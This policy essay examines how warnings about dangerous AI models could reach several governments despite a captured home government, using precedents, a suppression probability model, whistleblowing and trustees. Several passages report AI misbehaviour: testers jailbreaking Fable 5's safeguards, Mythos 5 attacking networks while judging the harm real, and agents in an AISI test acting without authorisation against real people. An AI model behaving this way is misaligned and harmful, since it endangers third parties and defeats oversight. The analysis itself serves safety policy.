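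WHO then had trouble getting the details. The Associated Press later reported that a government laboratory had decoded the virus more than a week before anybody published the genome, which other countries needed to develop tests. The AP also obtained recordings in which WHO officials complained privately about the lack of data while WHO publicly praised China's openness. A hub that needs a government's cooperation has a strong reason to avoid offending it, and an AI hub would face the same pressure if most of the leading developers were in one country.

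The people who shared information first suffered for it. The authorities closed the Shanghai team's laboratory for "rectification" the day after the team published the genome. Li caught the virus and died in February. A month later, a Chinese government inquiry found that the police had acted improperly, and the police withdrew their reprimand of him.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the COVID-19 crisis for WHO's members, concluded in 2021 that the International Health Regulations constrained rapid action more than they helped it. It recommended letting WHO publish information about an outbreak immediately, without the government's approval. The 2024 amendments only partly met this recommendation, because WHO must still consult the government before sharing information about an outbreak on its territory.

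The scientists in Shanghai could sequence the virus without the government's help because they had a sample from a patient. Researchers in several countries could do the same once infected people had travelled there. But nobody outside the developer has a copy of an unreleased AI model, so if officials silence the few employees who have tested it, nobody else will discover the danger.

### Nuclear-test monitoring

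The organisation that monitors nuclear tests, usually known as the CTBTO, sends the same data to all its member states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban every nuclear explosion, but it has not come into force because several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. The CTBTO, a preparatory organisation in Vienna, has still built most of a planned network of 337 stations and laboratories. They record shocks in the ground and the oceans, very low-frequency sound, and radioactive material in the air.

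The stations transmit their measurements to a data centre in Vienna, mostly by satellite. Member states can get both the raw measurements and the centre's analysis. The CTBTO doesn't rule on whether an explosion was a nuclear test, so each government reaches its own conclusion. When North Korea tested a bomb in February 2013, member states had the first data little more than an hour later, before North Korea announced the test.

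A host country can still interfere with its own stations. On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a Russian naval test range near the village of Nyonoksa killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels nearby. Two Russian stations that measure airborne radioactivity stopped transmitting two days later, and two more soon followed. A Russian deputy foreign minister said his country supplied such data voluntarily. But other stations had already recorded the explosion, and the CTBTO publicly confirmed that the Russian ones had stopped transmitting.

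The missing data attracted attention because the stations normally transmit all the time, but silence on the US-China channel for AI incidents is normal. AI developers could avoid this problem by running an agreed set of tests every month and sending the scores to several safety institutes at once, even if the results were unremarkable. If a government ordered a company to stop reporting, the institutes would notice within weeks.

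An AI notification system would be easier to cheat than the test-ban network. A seismometer records an explosion whether or not the country responsible wants it to, while an AI developer chooses which model to test and how thoroughly to test it. The developer could send an older model's scores instead of the dangerous one's. Institutes would need a way to confirm that the tests covered the developer's most capable model.

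Shared measurements don't always identify a culprit either. In June 2020, instruments in Sweden picked up traces of radioactive substances that come from nuclear reactors. According to Power Technology, Russia said that its monitoring stations had raised no alarm and that its two nuclear power plants in the region were working normally. No government appears to have publicly admitted responsibility.

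### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to parallel notification, because the company itself reports to two authorities. The act covers most software and connected devices on the European market. According to ComplexDiscovery, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must notify a national computer security team and ENISA simultaneously. It does this with one form on an online platform that ENISA runs. The duty also covers severe security incidents.

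The first warning is due within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report later. A company that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual revenue. Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations* explains that the 24 hours start when an initial assessment shows with sufficient certainty that somebody is exploiting the flaw. The company can't wait until it has found the cause or identified the attacker.

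The Act also applies to American and other non-EU manufacturers that sell in the EU, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper. An American software company may therefore have to warn European authorities within a day, even if the US government wants it to stay silent. This is a useful precedent for a duty to report AI capabilities.

The national team must then forward the notice "without delay" to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is available. Under Article 16 of the Act, as published by the European Union (2024), it may delay this in exceptional circumstances for justified cybersecurity reasons. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) defines three grounds for delay:

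- **Sensitive information.** The danger of sharing the notice outweighs the benefit, and restrictions on how recipients handle it wouldn't solve the problem. The European Commission (2026) gives the example of a manufacturer that expects to release a repair soon.
- **A problem with one recipient.** The team can hold the notice back from a particular national team and still send it to the others.
- **A compromised platform.** The team can delay sharing if a security incident has affected the reporting platform itself.

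A team that delays a notice must tell ENISA why. ENISA normally has the notice already, so a national team can't hide it completely. This protection is weaker in what the Act calls "particularly exceptional circumstances". In those cases, ENISA at first learns only that the manufacturer has sent a notice and that somebody has invoked security grounds, along with the kind of product and the general nature of the attack.

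One of these circumstances is that sharing the notice would harm the essential interests of the national team's own country. A captured government inside the EU could try to use this exception to keep other countries from learning the details. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA's New Guidance Confirms the Disclosure Delay Is for Vulnerabilities Only* (2026), the national team decides whether to apply the exception but can't apply it to severe incidents. Even when the team applies it, ENISA learns that the notice exists, much as foreign authorities would from a bare alert about an AI model.

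The platform opened on 11 September 2026 (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). By December, apparently no one had published a count of the notices that companies had filed or of those that national teams had delayed. It is therefore too early to say how quickly the teams share information, and no known case shows what happens if a government wants to suppress a notice.

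In Help Net Security's *The Cyber Resilience Act clock doesn't stop for weekends* (2026), Aurimas Bakas, who runs the compliance company Copla, says boards have focused more on the product labels due in December 2027 than on the reporting duty. The duty covers old products that are still in use, so companies need to know who runs software they sold years ago. At launch, companies could file reports only through a web form behind a secure login. Bakas advises them to name one person who can start the reporting clock at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, and to check that this person can log in from home.

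An AI developer would need to prepare in the same way for every government on its list. Without a shared form, an employee might have to get through four login screens before anyone abroad heard about the network-breaking model.

The Act wouldn't cover that model's capability. If the model found a serious flaw in a popular router, the duty to report it would begin only when there was reliable evidence that a malicious actor had exploited it. Even then, the duty would fall on the router's manufacturer. The AI developer would have to report under the Act only if attackers exploited its own products. A new law could keep the Act's deadlines and recipients but use a different trigger, such as a test result.

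### *Spycatcher*

Peter Wright, a retired officer of Britain's domestic intelligence service, MI5, wrote his memoir *Spycatcher* in Australia. In it he claimed that a former head of MI5 had probably been a Soviet agent, and that some MI5 officers had plotted against a prime minister, Harold Wilson. The British government sued in Australia to stop publication. In June 1986 two British newspapers, *The Observer* and *The Guardian*, reported some of the allegations, and the next month a judge temporarily barred them from printing more.

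An American publisher released the book in July 1987. The British government didn't sue in the United States, because the First Amendment made success very unlikely, and travellers soon brought copies back to Britain. Later that month the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, kept the temporary orders in force by three votes to two. Lord Bridge, who dissented, warned that the ban would look more and more ridiculous as copies spread.

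In October 1988 the Lords refused to make the ban permanent. They agreed that Wright had broken a lifelong duty of confidence. But a government that asks a court to protect its secrets has to show that publication would harm the public interest, and anybody could already read this book, so further newspaper reports would do no harm. *The Sunday Times* still had to give up its profits from an extract it had printed just before the American publication. The *Progressive* case in the United States also collapsed once other people had published the secret.

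These cases are encouraging for a developer that wants to publish a warning abroad. They help much less with a confidential notice, because a warning that only four governments have read is still secret. A British judge could accept that AISI already knew about a model and still forbid the company to tell anyone else. The temporary orders against the newspapers also lasted more than two years, longer than a captured government would need.

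Wright lived in Tasmania, so British courts had little power over him. An AI company's executives would take a much greater risk, because they usually live in the country whose government they would be defying, and the company's computers are often there too.

The Australian case offers some protection to people who receive a warning. In June 1988 the High Court of Australia ruled that Australian courts would not enforce another government's interest in keeping its intelligence secrets. An Australian judge might similarly refuse if a captured American government asked for an order to stop an Australian university from discussing a notice. The American government could still pressure the Australian government.

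## How much protection extra recipients add, and how to send a notice before it is blocked

The benefit of warning three foreign institutes as well as the developer's own government depends mainly on whether the notice gets out of the country. The formula below shows why. Nobody has measured the probabilities for AI, so all those used in the calculations are invented, and they are useful for comparing designs but not for estimating real risk.

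### A small model of suppression

Let *h* be the chance that the home government wants to suppress a warning. Let *g* be the chance that it then stops the notice from leaving, and *f* the chance that all the foreign recipients fail to act on a notice that does leave. A recipient might ignore the notice, misunderstand it or agree to keep quiet. The chance of suppression is then:

*h*[*g* + (1 − *g*)*f*]

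If *h* = 0.3 and the home government is the only recipient, the chance of suppression is 30%. Suppose we add three foreign recipients that each fail independently with probability 0.3, and the home government can't block anything (*g* = 0). All three then fail with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, and the chance of suppression falls to 0.3 × 0.027, or about 0.8%.

That result is too optimistic because it assumes that recipients fail independently and that the home government cannot stop the notice. The table shows the effect of dropping these assumptions one at a time.

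| Foreign recipients | Independent failures, no blocking | A fifth of failure risk shared, no blocking | A fifth shared, 80% chance of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 25.8% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 3.5% | 24.7% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.2% | 24.4% |
| 10 | Under 0.001% | 1.8% | 24.4% |

### Why allies may fail together

A hospital with three backup generators is well protected if one breaks, but a single flood can stop all three if they are in the same basement. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, defines it as two or more items failing within a set time because of a single shared cause. The chance that everything fails is then higher than the product of the separate chances, as Čepin explains in *Common Cause Failures*.

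A standard way to allow for this is to split each recipient's risk of failure into a shared part and a separate part. If a fifth of the 0.3 risk is shared, the shared part is 0.06 and the separate part is 0.24. All three recipients fail if the shared cause occurs or if each fails for its own reasons, so *f* is roughly 0.06 + 0.24³ = 0.074. Suppression is then 2.2%, almost three times the earlier figure.

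Adding recipients doesn't remove the risk they share. In the NASA presentation *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) attributes about a tenth of all failures to common causes and finds that going beyond two or three identical units usually adds little protection. That figure comes from engineered systems, and the shared fraction could easily be higher among allied governments. If half of each recipient's risk were shared, the probability of suppression would be 4.6%.

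Britain, Japan and Canada all depend on the United States for defence and intelligence, so a president who wanted to keep them silent could threaten all three at once. Their institutes also need access to American models, and a single US order can cut off that access everywhere, as the June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did. The Stack's *Anthropic forced to switch off new models by abrupt export control* quotes Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who pointed out that AISI couldn't help Anthropic fix the weaknesses that worried the US government while the ban lasted. Even without threats, the allies can all fail to act on a warning, for instance if each waits for American agencies to assess it first.

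Jones recommends using different technologies and manufacturers, and avoiding shared control, power or location. The equivalent for notices is to include a country that depends less on the home government, even if its institute is weaker. Suppose such a country replaces the third ally and fails half the time, but independently of the other recipients. Then *f* is (0.06 + 0.24²) × 0.5 = 0.059, which is lower than with the more reliable ally. It is hard to find a country that is independent of the home government but is not a rival that would exploit the warning. Washington would accept Switzerland or Brazil more readily than China.

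Blocking matters much more than any of this. If *g* is 0.8, the chance of suppression with the original three allies is 0.3[0.8 + (0.2 × 0.074)], or 24%. Even perfect recipients couldn't bring it below 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%, because they can't act on a notice they never receive. Halving *g* to 0.4 would cut it to 13%, while adding seven more allies would cut it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Designers should probably stop at three or four foreign recipients and put the remaining effort into getting the notice out.

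The formula also assumes that the developer tries to send the notice. If its executives side with the captured government, they won't send it, and *g* is effectively 1.

### The cost of leaks

Each additional recipient could leak the notice. If four recipients, including the home government, each have a 5% chance of leaking it independently, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) raises a similar concern about chips that report how developers use them. Giving the data to a government agency makes a leak more likely, and developers who fear for their trade secrets may resist.

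Every notice could leak, but extra recipients prevent suppression only when the home government wants to suppress the notice. If *h* were 3% instead of 30%, three allies would lower the chance of suppression from 3% to 0.2%, even with no blocking, while the chance of a leak would still rise from 5% to 18.5%. That added risk could be acceptable for a bare alert, since leaking it does limited damage and suppressing it might help somebody seize power, but it would be far too dangerous if every recipient also got the attack code.

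The home government's power to block notices makes the tradeoff worse. With *h* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.8, about 92% of the notices that reach foreign governments are ones the home government never wanted to suppress. The allies therefore face most of the risk of leaks but get little of the protection against capture.

### False alarms and how many recipients should agree

The June order, which took both models offline worldwide, may have been based on a false alarm. At Anthropic's request, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the government's report on the jailbreak. She saw "the model working as intended", according to an article in *The Atlantic* quoted by Willison (2026). Officials disagreed, but if Moussouris was right, one government's mistake was enough to shut down both models.

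More recipients mean more chances for somebody to overreact. One remedy is to require several recipients to agree before any of them acts. Suppose each of three foreign recipients has a 10% chance of overreacting to a harmless notice and, as before, a 30% chance of failing to act on a real one. Suppose also that all the failures are independent and that the home government can't block the notice.

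| Who must agree before anyone acts | Chance of a false alarm | Chance that nobody acts on a real danger | Chance of suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one recipient | 27.1% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 21.6% | 6.5% |
| All three | 0.1% | 65.7% | 19.7% |

Requiring two recipients to agree removes most false alarms but makes suppression about eight times as likely. Requiring all three would be a serious mistake, because the home government would then need to win over only one of them.

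A sensible rule for acting on a notice would depend on what the recipient wants to do. A single government should be free to take minor precautions on its own networks as soon as it receives a notice. Before it takes a major step that affects other countries, such as banning a product, it should wait for another institute to check the evidence. The two institutes should use different tests, so that a flaw in one test doesn't mislead both. Neither kind of action should ever require the home government's agreement.

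### Sending the notice before anyone can stop it

A developer can lower *g* in several ways, but most work only if its executives want to warn other countries. They therefore offer little protection if the developer is allied with the captured government.

| Method | Who could still stop the notice | Would an allied developer use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, automatic sending | Executives, or officials who forbid it in advance | No. It could switch the system off |
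| Triggers fixed in advance | Whoever runs the tests or can change the threshold | Perhaps for show, while testing a weaker model |
| Standing government consent | A government that withdraws its consent | No. Permission doesn't oblige it to send anything |
| Staff or subsidiaries abroad | The parent company, by keeping the results from them | No |
| Protected whistleblowers | Executives who limit who knows, or officials who threaten the employee | No, but an employee could act without its help |
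| Release by a trustee | Executives who deposit nothing, or a government that pressures the trustee | No. It might deposit a misleading report |

If every government receives the notice at the same time, the home government can stop it only if officials expected it. If American officials instead read it on Monday and AISI is due to receive it on Wednesday, the officials have two days to stop the second delivery by phoning the chief executive or sending an export-control letter. In June 2026 American officials reportedly asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, so even a gap of a few hours may be too long.

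The testing software could also email a brief alert to every recipient automatically as soon as a score crossed the threshold, without an executive's approval. A software bug might then send a false alarm to officials in four countries. The first alert should therefore be labeled as the result of a single unconfirmed test, and a person at the company should confirm or correct it within a day. Recipients should treat a retraction with some suspicion, because a captured government might have demanded it.

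Automatic sending needs a trigger that nobody has to interpret. Anthropic wrote after the June dispute that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and it began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposed scale scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
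- How little work does it take to turn into a real attack?
- How easily could somebody find or obtain it?

A similar scale might work for dangerous capabilities. The first two questions would apply easily to the network-breaking model, but the others would need rewriting, because that model is dangerous even if nobody bypasses a safeguard. Anthropic describes its scale as a way for developers and governments to discuss risks in consistent terms, and has asked for criticism. Governments should still choose the score that triggers a notice, since a company would be tempted to set it just above its own results.

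Standing consent means the home government approves a whole category of notices while it is still honest. It could issue a general export licence for notices sent in a standard form to named institutes, and include matching permission in its contracts with developers. A company's lawyers would then have no reason to hold a notice back while they studied the export rules.

A captured government could revoke this consent, but it would have to do so openly, which would alert the institutes. The consent would last longer if Congress put it in a statute, which the president couldn't repeal alone. The statute could also delay any suspension by 60 days, giving developers time to send what they already knew. None of this would prevent an official from quietly asking a company not to use its permission.

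A developer with an office abroad could have someone there send the notice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its June models names an Irish subsidiary as the official provider of its models in the European Economic Area. A director in Dublin could notify a regulator in person without going through American officials. But she can report only what the parent company has told her, and the June order showed that the US government can cut foreign employees off from a model overnight. So her office would need to receive test results routinely, before any of them were alarming. The American executives could still be punished for what she sent.

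### Whistleblowers

An employee can send a warning even if the company's leaders have sided with the captured government. Whistleblowing is therefore the most promising method in the table for that case, although one person must take a great risk.

The EU already has a suitable channel, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It lets people with a professional connection to a developer report anonymously to the AI Office, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. These people include employees, contractors, shareholders and board members, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026).

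AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) explains that the channel is open to people outside the EU, so an engineer in California can use it too. It also says that only three dedicated staff receive the reports. AIWI, which helps AI whistleblowers find lawyers, advised on the channel and calls it excellent news, but says that it can't verify the protections in practice.

Americans have much weaker legal protection than Europeans. EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation only since 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. AIWI says this covers people whose contracts fall under EU law. A Californian might get some protection from the US Securities and Exchange Commission if the information showed that the company had materially misled its shareholders, but this would do little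 for an engineer whose company had misled only the public.

The channel may also be too slow. The AI Office promises to acknowledge a report within seven days and to give the result of its investigation, normally within three months. Those deadlines are reasonable for an ordinary breach of the law, but a report that a government has taken over a model that can break into networks needs an answer the same day. The AI Office could set up an urgent queue for claims about dangerous capabilities, with someone on duty who can alert national cybersecurity agencies.

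American proposals focus on warnings to the home government. Chuck Grassley and Senate colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which went to a committee in May 2025. Grassley's office said in *ICYMI* (2025) that some companies' severance and confidentiality agreements discourage employees from disclosing information to the federal government, including Congress. The bill could be very useful if the White House alone had been captured, because a senator could still hold hearings. A law meant for cases where more of the government had been captured would also have to protect an employee who told a listed foreign institute.

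Legal protection doesn't help if nobody who might speak up knows about the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), like Forethought, warns that a small group with privileged access to advanced AI could carry out a coup. If the five people who know about a model are all loyal to the leader, none of them will report it, even to an anonymous inbox in Brussels. Companies could make this less likely by requiring people from several teams to see every serious test result.

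### Trustees

A trustee is an outside person or firm that holds a report and releases it under agreed conditions. For example, the developer could give a law firm in Zurich each report of a test result that crosses the threshold. The firm would send the report to the listed governments after three days unless all of them had confirmed that they had it.

The firm should rely on the governments' confirmations and ignore any message from the developer calling off the release. Otherwise officials could force an executive to write that everything was fine. The firm should release the report by default, since a developer under a secrecy order may be unable to ask for help.

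A single trustee could leak the report or give in to pressure. The developer can reduce both risks by encrypting the report and splitting the key among five trustees in different countries, so that any three can rebuild it but two learn nothing. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a key this way in 1979. For illustration, if each trustee independently had a 5% chance of leaking its share, the chance that at least three would leak would be about 0.1%. If each also had an independent 30% chance of failing to hand over its share when needed, the release would fail about 16% of the time. Letting any two trustees rebuild the key would make release more reliable but leaks more likely.

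The trustees would need the report before the home government learned of it, because an order to send nothing abroad would apply to a trustee such as a Zurich law firm as well as to AISI. Technical attachments might need an export licence, so the safest deposit would contain only the alert and the test scores.

### When a foreign institute finds the danger itself

Independent detection doesn't depend on a notice getting through, because a foreign government learns of the danger from its own work. In June 2026, for example, AISI tested the safeguards against hacking requests in Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic gave AISI the launch version of the safeguards and let its staff choose how to test them. AISI told Anthropic, which published the findings, that the testers got around some of the safeguards within a few hours and made further progress over about two more days, but couldn't yet get around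 them reliably on long tasks.

AISI called these results interim and warned against using them to compare the safeguards with those of other models. The Stack reports that on 9 June AISI's red-team lead, Xander Davies, wrote publicly of "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to comply with most dangerous requests. The American order came three days later, but nobody has shown that his post prompted it. The US government couldn't have kept the finding from the British government, because Britain's own institute made it.

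AISI also tested early versions of Mythos 5 with the safeguards off. The model completed one simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once it was inside. This is the closest real parallel to the network-breaking model, and Britain didn't need an official American notice to learn about it. The test networks had no human defenders, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks on a well-guarded military system.

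Another discovery came from the July test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, so the British institute learned something about several developers from one incident.

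All this work depended on developers granting access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in 2025 Anthropic described giving government researchers several versions of its systems, including non-public ones, along with internal security information. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its testers have found vulnerabilities in every system they have examined, so AISI will probably find something if it has a model and some time. But it had no early access to Mythos 5.1 that September, and an allied developer could refuse access or supply a weaker model.

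Without access, a foreign government has to look for indirect signs, such as large chip purchases, unexplained cyberattacks or a sudden silence from a company's researchers. *The Closing Window* recommends tracking progress abroad partly to notice when a rival is approaching a dangerous threshold. It also warns that officials who can't see how AI development is progressing might not know that a catastrophically dangerous model exists. Even the developer's own government faces this problem, and foreign governments usually see less.

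Suppose, for illustration, that AISI has a 50% chance of finding a danger by itself, whatever happens to the notice. With three allies and *g* = 0.8, the chance of suppression would fall from 24% to 12%, a bigger improvement than any number of extra recipients could achieve. But a government determined to block the notice would probably cut off AISI's access too. If that reduced AISI's chance to 10%, the chance of suppression would be 22%.

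## What foreign governments can do once they have been warned

Suppose the bare alert about the network-breaking model reaches AISI before American officials can stop it. Staff in London have to judge whether the alert is true without access to the model. If they believe it, British ministers have to decide how hard to press the developer, and whether to challenge an American government that Britain relies on for intelligence and advanced AI. A government can protect its own networks without permission, but it has much less influence over a model that runs on American computers.

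### Checking whether a warning is true

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is probably better prepared for this than any other government body. It calls itself the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research, and it has tested frontier models since November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI's pre-deployment tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. Several other national institutes use AISI's testing software, Inspect, so they could repeat one of its tests fairly easily.

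The budget of its American counterpart, CAISSI, may be even smaller than the $15 million a year that Delo gave. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV, puts it at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of AISI's. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It isn't clear over how many years AISI will receive the money.

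CAISSI's small budget would matter most if the captured government were not American. Google DeepMind is based in London, so a warning about one of its models might need to reach Washington, where a much smaller team would have to check it. CAISSI has some experience with foreign models. In 2025, under an earlier name, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The EU's AI Office had more than 125 employees in 2025, but these included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and the office also promotes the use of AI in Europe. It doesn't appear to have published a series of model tests like AISI's. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety, so it would probably need contractors' help to check an alert.

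| Recipient | Resources | Testing record | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Nearly $90 million a year, before the money announced in October 2026 | Frontier models since November 2023 | None; it relies on their cooperation |
| CAISSI | $10 million to $15 million a year | American models and some Chinese ones | None of its own, but the Commerce Department can restrict exports |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Little published | Can demand information and access, restrict a model's sale and seek fines |

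A recipient with only the bare alert can still compare it with what it already knows. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* says AISI had found that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete by themselves was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time to under five months, and it says the strongest models since then are improving faster still. If the alert described a model slightly ahead of this trend, AISI could reasonably take precautions while it waited for the evidence. A claim far ahead of the trend would need more checking, but would also be more worrying if true.

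Checking can itself cause harm. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* describes a hacking test that AISI ran 122 times in July 2026, using several models with internet access and some safety filters switched off. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. AISI published its account a week later, much quicker than OpenAI's warning to Australia.

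If this can happen at the most experienced institute, it could easily happen at a new one rushing to check an alarming notice. An institute without a well-isolated test network should probably ask AISI or another partner to run the tests.

### The EU's legal powers

The AI Office has legal powers that AISI lacks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, mainly through this office. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from a developer. If these aren't enough to assess compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through the developer's API or other technical means, including source code.

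If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce the risk. The Commission can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the underlying rules, giving misleading answers or refusing access.

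A warning from someone other than the developer can also start this process. The Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts who can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a concrete risk at EU level. AISI or a whistleblower could also take evidence to the office. Article 78 lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have a confidentiality agreement with it, so the office could in principle pass what it learns to British or Japanese regulators.

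These powers are hard to apply to the network-breaking model because its developer has never put it on the European market. The Act generally doesn't cover research, testing or development before a model goes on sale. The Commission can't withdraw a model that isn't sold in Europe, and the company's lawyers would argue that the Commission can't demand the test results either. The Commission would have a stronger claim to those results if the company sold a weaker version of the same model in Europe.

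Even if the Commission had jurisdiction, the American government could order the company not to answer. The executives would then have to choose between a European fine and prosecution at home, and they would probably pay the fine. A total ban on the company's products in Europe would immediately hurt European customers but would not stop American officials from using the model.

These powers are more useful earlier, while the home government is still willing to let developers cooperate. A company that expects the AI Office to ask hard questions, as it is doing in its investigation of OpenAI, has a reason to keep good records and send complete notices. If a government is later captured, the office may already have useful information about the developer's models.

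### What OpenAI and Anthropic told British MPs

Britain has no equivalent powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. AISI regained its early access to American models in October, 17 days after Politico reported the White House's request to withhold them, but it had no legal power to demand that access.

In the same month, a committee of MPs asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they would do if British agencies found one of their models dangerous. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that the warning could come from AISI or from MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, Britain's three main intelligence agencies. Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said the company would check such a warning immediately and treat it as a top priority. If OpenAI controlled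 the model, it could pause deployment or training, or decide not to release the model.

Anthropic's representative, Lord Booth-Smith, went a little further, saying the company would withdraw a model from the market if any of the agencies presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous.

Both men also said that models can run on other companies' infrastructure, where the developer doesn't have full control. Duff Gordon said OpenAI doesn't always control a model when somebody else provides it to users, so neither company can promise to switch off every copy.

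These answers are encouraging for an ordinary safety problem. A British agency that finds a serious flaw knows the companies will at least look at it, and the MPs have the companies' answers on record. But the companies would decide for themselves what counted as convincing, and no law requires them to keep their word.

The promises give much less protection against a captured American government. If the US military ran its own copy of the network-breaking model, the developer might be unable to turn it off. Withdrawing the model from the market would be pointless because it was never on the market. If the president ordered the company to keep the model running, the company's statement to a British committee would give it no legal defence for refusing.

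Britain may strengthen its position by requiring companies to report serious AI incidents. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that the government would consider such a law. IT Pro quotes Stuart Harvey, a technology executive, who suggested making transparency a condition of operating in Britain. Parliament could write such a condition to cover test results as well as incidents. But Britain is a smaller market than the EU, and a developer might leave rather than reveal its most sensitive work.

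### Why a government might keep quiet

Even if AISI believed the warning, ministers might not want to confront Washington. According to Stanford AI Index figures cited in Delo, American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers one. Hospitals, banks and government offices that use American models would suffer if Washington cut them off. It briefly cut off access to two models in June, even though it had no quarrel with Britain.

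An American president who wanted to punish a British minister for publishing a warning could do the same deliberately. He could also threaten tariffs or withhold intelligence. If he made the threat privately, the public would see only that the British government had decided not to comment.

AISI couldn't easily act alone if ministers told it to stay silent, because it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and its staff are bound by the same secrecy laws as other officials. Taylor (2026) says in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute keeps Britain in touch with both the United States and China but has to do so carefully. A more independent institute, with a legal right to publish its findings after a fixed period, would be harder for governments to silence.

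Some governments would also be tempted to keep the capability for themselves. Britain's GCHQ breaks into foreign networks, and its National Cyber Security Centre defends British ones. Like the American government, GCHQ has a process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws, and says it normally favours disclosure. But a model that could break into almost any network would be worth far more than one flaw. A captured American government might offer Britain a copy in exchange for silence. Ministers could persuade themselves that accepting was responsible because it would leave Britain better defended.

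Notifying several governments makes such a bargain harder to arrange, because the home government has to reach one with each of them. It also makes each bargain riskier, since any of the other governments might reveal what it knows. But a few close allies could all accept the same offer, particularly if they already share intelligence.

Deciding whether to warn a rival is harder. Suppose Britain learns that an American leader plans to use the model against Chinese military networks. If Britain told Beijing, China could repair its systems and the leader would lose some of his advantage. But Chinese officials might also try to copy the model, or conclude that their nuclear forces were about to become useless and act before that happened. Most British ministers would consider this warning a betrayal of an ally, and many would be right to worry about the consequences even if they believed the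 American government had been captured.

The case for warning a rival is much stronger when a danger threatens everybody and gives nobody an advantage. If a developer has lost control of a model that is copying itself across the internet, China needs to know for the same reasons Britain does. Governments could agree in advance that notices about loss of control go to rivals as well as allies, while notices about weapons go to a shorter list. Ministers would then not have to decide whom to warn overnight in a crisis.

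### Cooperation among middle powers

A country is less exposed to retaliation if it acts with others. In the autumn of 2026, 20 countries and the EU issued a joint statement, led by Norway and Finland, calling for measures to control frontier AI models. Chatham House describes the signatories as middle powers, countries with some influence but less than the United States or China. They include Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Chatham House doesn't count the last two as democracies.

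Britain did not sign. Ministers were trying to regain AISI's access to American models around that time, which might have made them cautious, but no public evidence connects the two.

Chatham House wants Britain to help coordinate these countries and take a leading role on AI security. It sees the statement as a possible sign that middle powers are building the networks they need, but acknowledges that the text is only a call to action. The statement contains no promise to act on a warning about an American model.

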